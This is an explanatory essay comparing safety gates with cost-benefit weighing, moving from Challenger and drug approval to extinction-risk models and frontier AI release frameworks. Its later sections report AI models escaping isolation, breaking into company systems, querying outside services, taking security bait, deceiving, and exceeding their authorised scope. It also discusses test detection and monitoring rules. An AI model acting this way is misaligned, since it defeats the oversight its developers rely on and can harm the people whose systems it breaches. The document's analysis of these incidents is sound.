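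The 53°F limit may not have been the right one. It was the edge of NASA's experience, not a temperature at which engineers knew the seals would fail, and gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. A strict limit might have delayed some launches that would have gone well while allowing others with the same faulty joint. A careful weighing could also have stopped the launch, since waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, but the people with the power to make that decision never heard the engineers' argument.

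The timing made matters worse because NASA had held its main readiness review on 15 January, when nobody knew how cold launch day would be. By the time the engineers objected, managers had already decided to go ahead with the countdown and fuelling. Checking early avoids some of this pressure. A check that depends on the weather has to come late, but officials can still agree on the pass mark early.

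### Box-ticking, gaming and tired reviewers

*Challenger* is also evidence against trusting gates too much, because NASA had many of them. Contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers reviewed the certificates, and two higher levels of management reviewed them again. The Commission found that NASA had followed this procedure in form. Yet the review paperwork, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem. NASA had a separate system for tracking anomalies from one flight to the next, but booster managers did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was never entered there.

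A list of gates can narrow people's attention. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured the surface of the right-hand booster at about 8°F (−13°C), much colder than the left-hand one. The team did not report the reading because the launch criteria set no limit for surface temperature. Inspectors with a general duty to look for danger, rather than a list to check, might have raised the alarm.

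Even the gates that did apply did not always make problems visible, because outsiders learn that a gate has failed only if someone is required to tell them. In 1985, after an O-ring had failed to seal on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a constraint on later launches. The booster project manager waived it six times in a row, and the top officials responsible for *Challenger* did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission found that managers first overlooked the faulty design of the booster joint, then failed to fix it once they knew, and finally accepted the danger of flying with it.

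People can also game a gate by passing its test without meeting its purpose. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A fixed, published test made this easier because the engineers knew which conditions the software had to detect. AI models that can detect a test create a similar problem. An AI developer may also prefer not to declare that its model has reached a threshold that triggers costly safeguards.

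Weighings can be gamed too, as the official who writes down 70% shows. But a gate makes gaming especially tempting near the pass mark, where a slightly higher score changes the verdict. Random inspections and tests under real conditions make cheating harder, but they also make the gate less predictable for honest applicants, who may reasonably want to know in advance what they must achieve.

Early checks can leave too little staff time for later ones. Suppose the office with three tests receives 100 applications and has 4,000 hours of staff time, but even the quickest order of tests requires 4,750. In that order, the office spends 200 hours on design checks and 1,400 on benefit-harm assessments for the 70 projects that pass. That leaves 2,400 hours for 63 safety evaluations, or about 38 hours each instead of 50. If the office does the safety evaluations second, it can spend the full 50 hours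 on each, but only 300 hours remain for benefit-harm assessments of the last 56 projects, or about 5 hours each instead of 20.

If review time runs short, the last check is the one that gets rushed, and the formula for the cheapest order doesn't account for this. An office that cares most about catching dangerous projects may therefore want the safety evaluation second, even though that order costs slightly more. It could also avoid rushing any check by accepting only 84 applications, the number it can expect to review properly in 4,000 hours. The other 16 would have to wait, including any that would do a lot of good.

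## The case for a single weighing, and the cost of delay

An approval office may delay or reject projects that would save lives. People who favour a single weighing argue that officials should count those lives alongside the harms that a gate prevents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which regulators block an activity until someone shows that it is safe, because blocking an activity can also be dangerous. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. A regulator who applied the principle to every option would have to forbid both building a reactor and not building it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and he values cost-benefit analysis partly because it makes them consider both.

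A gate avoids this contradiction because it applies only to the new project, which is what critics object to. An official who applies a gate never has to consider what happens if the project is rejected, and rejects a project that barely fails just like one that fails badly. If self-driving cars must be at least 10% safer than human drivers, a car that is 9% safer stays off the road even though it would prevent deaths, and so does a car that is twice as dangerous as a human driver.

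Critics also complain that gates imply different prices for the same harm. Suppose a regulator rejects any product that would kill more than 1 in 10,000 users. Two products would each have 10,000 users and kill 2 of them. One is worth £4m to its users and the other £400m. By rejecting both, the regulator gives up £2m of benefits per death avoided with the first product and £200m with the second. If road barriers save a life for every £2m spent, approving the second product and spending its benefits on barriers would save 200 lives, while the product would kill 2 people. The complaint about consistency is fair, but the 200 lives are hypothetical because nobody will make the product's users pay for barriers.

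### Approving drugs too early or too late

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or does not work, or by withholding one that would help. The first error is much easier to see. Thalidomide, a sedative that many countries allowed around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and their families could identify the cause. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became a national hero for refusing to approve it. Patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval rarely learn that it could have saved them, so officials who fear blame have a reason to delay.

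In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number had fallen in other countries too.

Beta blockers, which treat heart disease, illustrate both errors. Critics of the FDA pointed out that British patients could take several of these drugs years before Americans could. But one of them, practolol, turned out to damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the 1970s.

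The usual standard for a trial accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which chance would minimise the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, it was roughly 25%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1% and 2%. On these figures, the standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. This is a good argument for setting the standard separately for each disease, but it does not show that officials should drop the standard and weigh each drug afresh.

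### Self-driving cars that are slightly safer or nearly perfect

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, estimates the harm from delaying the sale of self-driving cars. It compares letting people buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with making people wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves's model estimates road deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. Users supply the assumptions listed in its documentation, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, how much people travel and how much safer ordinary cars become.

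RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this pair of futures. In the early-release future, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, only five years before cars go on sale in the late-release future, so much of the difference probably comes from the 20-year head start in adoption, not from faster learning.

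Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the 500 futures. At best the totals were comparable, and that required the cars to improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. They did not conclude that regulators should approve the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. Kalra thought the right threshold was somewhere between that and near perfection, because a bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

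Later experience casts some doubt on the assumption about learning. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo got these results with less than 0.01% of that distance. Kalra and Groves compared early and late sale to the public, but a company can also improve its cars with a small fleet of taxis.

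Waymo's comparison covers only city streets in places with little snow, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo also acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths with statistical reliability. At the American average of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about four deaths over that distance. Still, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, a difference of 841, and the choice of benchmark seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

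### Why a better average may not be enough

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is sufficient. They imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses.

In a related case, though without the deaths, American regulators documented Waymo taxis driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software and said all its cars were running the corrected version by 17 November 2025. A year later the regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the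 reported incidents occurred after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

A good average can also hide a computer driver's effect on safety. Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to its cars, which makes them much safer, and then adds a computer driver that makes them somewhat more dangerous. The cars still compare well with the national fleet, because many older cars lack automatic braking, but they would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Anyone weighing the options can correct for it by comparing the computer with a human driver in the same car.

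They also warn that one faulty software update could affect every car at once, so a good record does not rule out a sudden cluster of deaths. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better, and that the answers will matter more than statistics.

Koopman and Widen propose that a car must meet several conditions together, including lower overall harm, no careless driving and no shift of risk onto vulnerable people. These conditions are gates, but they change the decision less often than it seems. If Waymo can easily fix the school-bus fault, someone who only weighs harms and benefits will also require the fix, because the remaining danger is unnecessary. The two sides disagree only if the fault is hard to fix. Regulators could then keep the whole fleet off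 the road and accept more crashes, let it drive past school buses while engineers work on the problem, or keep the taxis away from school routes at certain hours, which would preserve most of the benefit.

### How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction against the benefits if it succeeds. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it.

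Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if δ × v < g. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, since they have more to lose and gain less from another purchase. So society should eventually switch the AI off.

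With a yearly risk of 1%, that point comes when v reaches 0.10/0.01, or 10. Jones first uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then v = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and v reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level in 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. With a yearly risk of 2%, the threshold for v falls to 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start.

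The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ, that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.

Jones then considers a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about the benefits.

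| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the usual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds little, because there is an upper limit on how good consumption can make a person's life. A lower death rate makes a large difference because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if they halve.

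Jones does not offer these figures as advice. He calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and says the model leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include a pause. After he corrected an error in his code, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### When to launch superintelligence

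In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching AI capable enough to cure ageing would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only options are launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. That holds for any risk below about 97%.

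Waiting changes the result considerably. In Bostrom's timing model, m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of disaster. His solution implies that people should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This gives the following limits:

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch once the risk is below |
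|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after 8.1 months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Another year of research would reduce it by about 2 percentage points, but in that year about 2% of people would die who would have survived an earlier launch. The weighing therefore produces a limit on risk, but that limit rises if safety research slows down. A regulator with a fixed limit would instead respond to slower research by making everyone wait longer.

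The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 2.6 years instead of 8.1 months. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same formula would lower the 19% limit to about 6%. The model also leaves out everyone not yet born, whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent.

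Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, typically for months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, coming soon if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This is close to a safety gate, although he sets the threshold by weighing costs and benefits.

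### When waiting is worth more than it seems

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits can undervalue waiting when a decision is irreversible. A developer who waits to flood a valley can learn what it is worth before deciding, whereas flooding it now cannot be undone.

An AI company that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position, because it cannot recall the copies. Suppose the model would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, there is an 80% chance that it is safe and would bring a benefit of 50, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe and would do 150 of harm. Testing during the first period would show whether it is safe.

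| Plan | First period | Second period, if safe | Second period, if unsafe | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 50 | −150 | 20 |
| Wait without testing, then publish | 0 | 50 | −150 | 10 |
| Wait and test, then publish only if safe | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Release now, withdraw if unsafe | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A company that compares publishing now with never publishing sees a gain of 20 and publishes, but it overlooks the third plan, which is worth 40. Waiting with the test is worth 30 more than waiting without it, a difference economists call the quasi-option value. The last row shows why irreversibility matters. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it before any harm occurs should release it at once.

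This argument supports more careful weighing, not a gate that no benefit can override. If the first-period benefit were 35 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 45 and would beat waiting. Waiting is also worthless if nobody runs the test, or if people can learn about the danger only by using the system, as Kalra and Groves believed was largely true of cars. Delay can cause irreversible losses too, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure. Jones mentions a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) in which delaying a powerful technology can be best if some of its harms are irreversible, but this still depends on how large the harms and benefits are.

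### Harms that nobody can estimate well

In Jones's first model, 40 years of AI is justified if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, but none is justified if the risk is 2%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two figures. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more general problem in 2009 while studying climate change. If the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size grows, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst chooses to include.

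Sunstein accepts part of this. When officials cannot assign probabilities and one option could end in catastrophe, he thinks they may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided they do not have to give up too much to avoid the catastrophe. This comes closer to supporting a gate, because the officials refuse the project without weighing its expected benefits. But people can disagree about the worst case of refusing. Someone who thinks AI might soon cure ageing will say that a long delay would also leave billions of people to die.

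The argument also doesn't support every kind of gate. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe requires an estimate that nobody can make. Officials could instead require something they can check, such as a record of passed tests or a working way to shut the system down. Bostrom grants that allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. Passing a test may also be weak evidence of safety, since in his model a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes any single test four times out of five.

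### Who gains and who bears the risk

A single total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of self-driving cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars save a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians never chose to ride in them. Early release can also put today's road users at greater risk so that engineers learn how to protect future ones. A 2020 European Commission report recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

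This objection supports a real gate, a limit on the added risk to any one group, because passengers have no right to endanger pedestrians, however much they gain. But this limit, if applied strictly, would rule out some measures that most people accept. Early airbags saved thousands of Americans but killed more than a hundred children. Regulators kept the airbags, had manufacturers redesign them, and told parents to put children in the back seat.

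A catastrophe from advanced AI would threaten everyone, but people would not gain equally from taking the risk. In Jones's model, poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people because extra income benefits them more. Bostrom finds that people who are old or seriously ill should prefer an earlier launch, since they may not live to see a later one, while young and healthy people can wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, adds that people who care only about their own survival should take greater risks than would be best for humanity. A developer weighing its own interests may therefore favour a launch that someone weighing the public's interests would reject, even if both use the same estimate of the danger.

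Supporters of a single weighing can respond by giving extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this would usually favour an earlier launch, because poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. Concern for the worst off therefore does not generally support a gate on AI. Consent is a better argument for the gate, since a healthy 20-year-old who would prefer to wait has not agreed to a 19% chance of death so that others can have a cure sooner.

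## Thresholds and required safeguards in AI release decisions

Applying Bostrom's or Jones's limits on risk requires knowing the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate that well. AI companies therefore base most of their gates on a model's abilities, which they can test. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company has to put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, and sometimes before continuing to train it.

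### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the line in the EU's AI Act | Easy to measure, and to forecast early in development | Only loosely related to risk |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Closer to risk, and easier to test than risk itself | The harm also depends on who uses the model and on the safeguards |
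| Risk | The yearly chance of a successful attack must not rise by more than a stated amount | Limits the thing that people care about | Estimates are very unreliable |

Compute thresholds identify models to examine more closely, and capability thresholds trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds mainly help people decide where to set the capability thresholds.

Suppose a company will accept at most 0.001 extra biological attacks a year from a model. It believes that 200 people a year would seek the model's help with an attack, and that without safeguards this help would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That makes 0.02 extra attacks a year, so the safeguards must stop at least 95% of these people. The company can write a rule that a model this capable needs safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, and its staff can apply that rule without estimating the probability of an attack.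 But if 2,000 people would try, the safeguards must stop 99.5%, and the company has no good way to tell which estimate of the number of people is right.

Because risk estimates are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues hold that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They think a limit fixed in advance leaves a company less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But a strict limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Other considerations can override a threshold that only informs a decision, so it is not a gate. Under their proposal, the gate is the capability threshold together with its required safeguards, and benefits are considered earlier, when somebody chooses the acceptable level of risk.

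At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Most have defined these thresholds by model capability. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three companies. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient.

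Numerical limits on risk remain rare. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is not a complete risk threshold, because the company does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Compute thresholds are now found mainly in law. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties, partly because its own framework does not depend on those thresholds.

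### How a model passes through OpenAI's framework

OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track under its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. An ability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the company can measure the ability, frontier AI makes the harm newly possible, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify, each with two thresholds.

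| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
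| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Staff test each new model, trying to draw out its full abilities, and compare the results with the thresholds. A model below the High threshold needs no special safeguards under this framework. A model that reaches High generally needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before the public can use it. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff can use it.

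OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework required it to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified them.

The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. They must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives benefits as the reason for building such models, but a large benefit cannot make up for weak safeguards, so this is a gate, with a possible exception in a clause about rivals' models. However, "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. A decision-maker who expects a model to speed up medical research may sincerely accept safeguards as sufficient when a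 colleague would reject them, and no one could tell from the wording that the expected benefit had made the difference.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's Astra models have been the framework's hardest test so far. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. A different model had shown in July what such abilities could lead to. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an internal research model got around its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

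OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the two events. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a written temperature limit would have done for *Challenger*.

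On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

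OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards protected against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting without permission. To test the second, staff gave models the hardest tasks from the test in which the July break-in had happened and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none. The company judged the safeguards sufficient, but at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

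The rating delayed a valuable product and narrowed its release. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which required a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run under new requirements on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. Those requirements may amount to the missing standard. The rule also leaves unclear whether a company must halt when it cannot rule out a Critical ability. But the September announcement reports only how often Astra refused forbidden cyber requests in tests, not what refusal rate would have prevented its release.

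### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment tests

Four weeks later OpenAI stopped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The model failed on alignment, which means behaving as its developers intend. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of honestly reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It also went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

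GPT-6.1 was stopped by a test of how it tends to behave. No capability threshold explains this decision, because GPT-6 Astra already had a Critical rating and was on sale.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 looks like a safety gate, because the model promised more benefit than GPT-6. But a cost-benefit weighing that counts deception heavily could have led to the same decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the company as needing to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. To tell which approach OpenAI used, outsiders would need to know the safety threshold and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. The decision was also less final than some headlines suggested, since the company plans to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model.

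Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that OpenAI was the one to make it. Every developer gains financially from having the best model on the market, and after the announcement some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps deciding sensibly, its rivals may not. A better test would not resolve this objection, because it concerns who controls the gate. The commercial cost of the decision suggests that OpenAI took the gate seriously, but it also shows how strong the temptation will be to relax the safety requirements next time.

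### Safety cases and review at each stage

On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a particular setting. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, to training.

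Under a threshold policy, staff check whether a model has reached a certain level and, if so, apply the safeguards listed for that level. A safety case also requires them to explain why those safeguards are enough for the particular model and use. The difference is greatest when a model scores just below a threshold. A threshold policy may then require nothing further, but staff making a safety case must give reasons for trusting the score.

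*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write safety cases and share what they learned, and suggested that governments might use the cases to check compliance with future rules. But reviewers can find a safety case clear and well supported and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody has to set the limit on acceptable risk separately. Khlaaf and West accuse Google DeepMind of getting this step backwards.

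In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage of a model's life. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and the model must pass it before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages as follows.

| Stage | Who uses the model and how | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
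| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

Deploying a model internally greatly increases risk, even if the company never intends to sell it, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model is aligned and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of staff's past coding work to see how the model would behave in ordinary use.

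A review between stages cannot catch a failure inside a stage, and a gate that applies only at release comes too late for risks that emerge during development. On 20 September an agent in training found a fault in the isolated network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August rule allowed only 30 minutes. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, likewise warns that risks are emerging earlier, during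 development.

The next release came in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers internal deployment separately. It lists the evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds before discussing safeguards, the same order as the framework.

### The rule that only the mission counts

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 added another constraint on its safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, explains that the company's directors must consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can require measures to reduce risk and can halt a model's release.

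The rule works like one of Raz's exclusionary reasons. Directors normally have to consider profit, but the rule requires them to ignore it here. A director who believes that a delay will cost investors billions must not count that loss against the delay.

This rule is narrower than a safety gate, however. It bars directors from counting shareholders' gains, but they may still weigh benefits to the public against the risk, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who thought that a risky model would cure many diseases could argue for releasing it without breaking the rule.

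The committee does use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice and had asked for more information or data before its final review many other times. The campaign calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which seems fair. A delay gives staff time to repair a model, so two delays don't show whether the committee would refuse a model outright if the company badly wanted to release it.

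### Google DeepMind's framework

In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to proceed with an application that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, instead uses "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version sets them for help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for AI that speeds up AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to give staff time to prepare before a model reaches that level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that when a model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body reviews and approves a response plan. If the model reaches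 a level for misuse, the company writes a safety case and generally releases the model only after a governance body finds that case adequate.

The two companies' frameworks are alike in structure, but DeepMind made the safety case a condition of release earlier. Its early alert also addresses a problem OpenAI faced in August, when the company had to build Critical safeguards for a model that might already have needed them. OpenAI is clearer about who can refuse a release. It names the chief executive or a designee, while DeepMind's framework refers to bodies "such as" three internal councils.

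Neither framework includes a formal cost-benefit analysis after the safety gate. The company has already decided that the model is worth building, much as a British safety inspector assumes that a chemical plant should exist. Benefits can still affect how strict the gate is. When DeepMind introduced its framework, it warned that stronger safeguards may slow innovation and limit access, and called for balancing these drawbacks against the reduction in risk.

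### Acceptable risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates specific uses of AI and general-purpose models separately. The uses it classifies as high-risk include hiring, exam marking and the triage of emergency patients. Under Article 9(5), the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

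Article 9(5) requires risks to be reduced in nearly the same order as for insulin pumps. The provider first removes or reduces each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for what remains, and finally gives users information and, where appropriate, training. The medical device standard also allows a manufacturer to weigh benefits against a risk that is still too high, but Article 9(5) has no such step and does not mention benefits.

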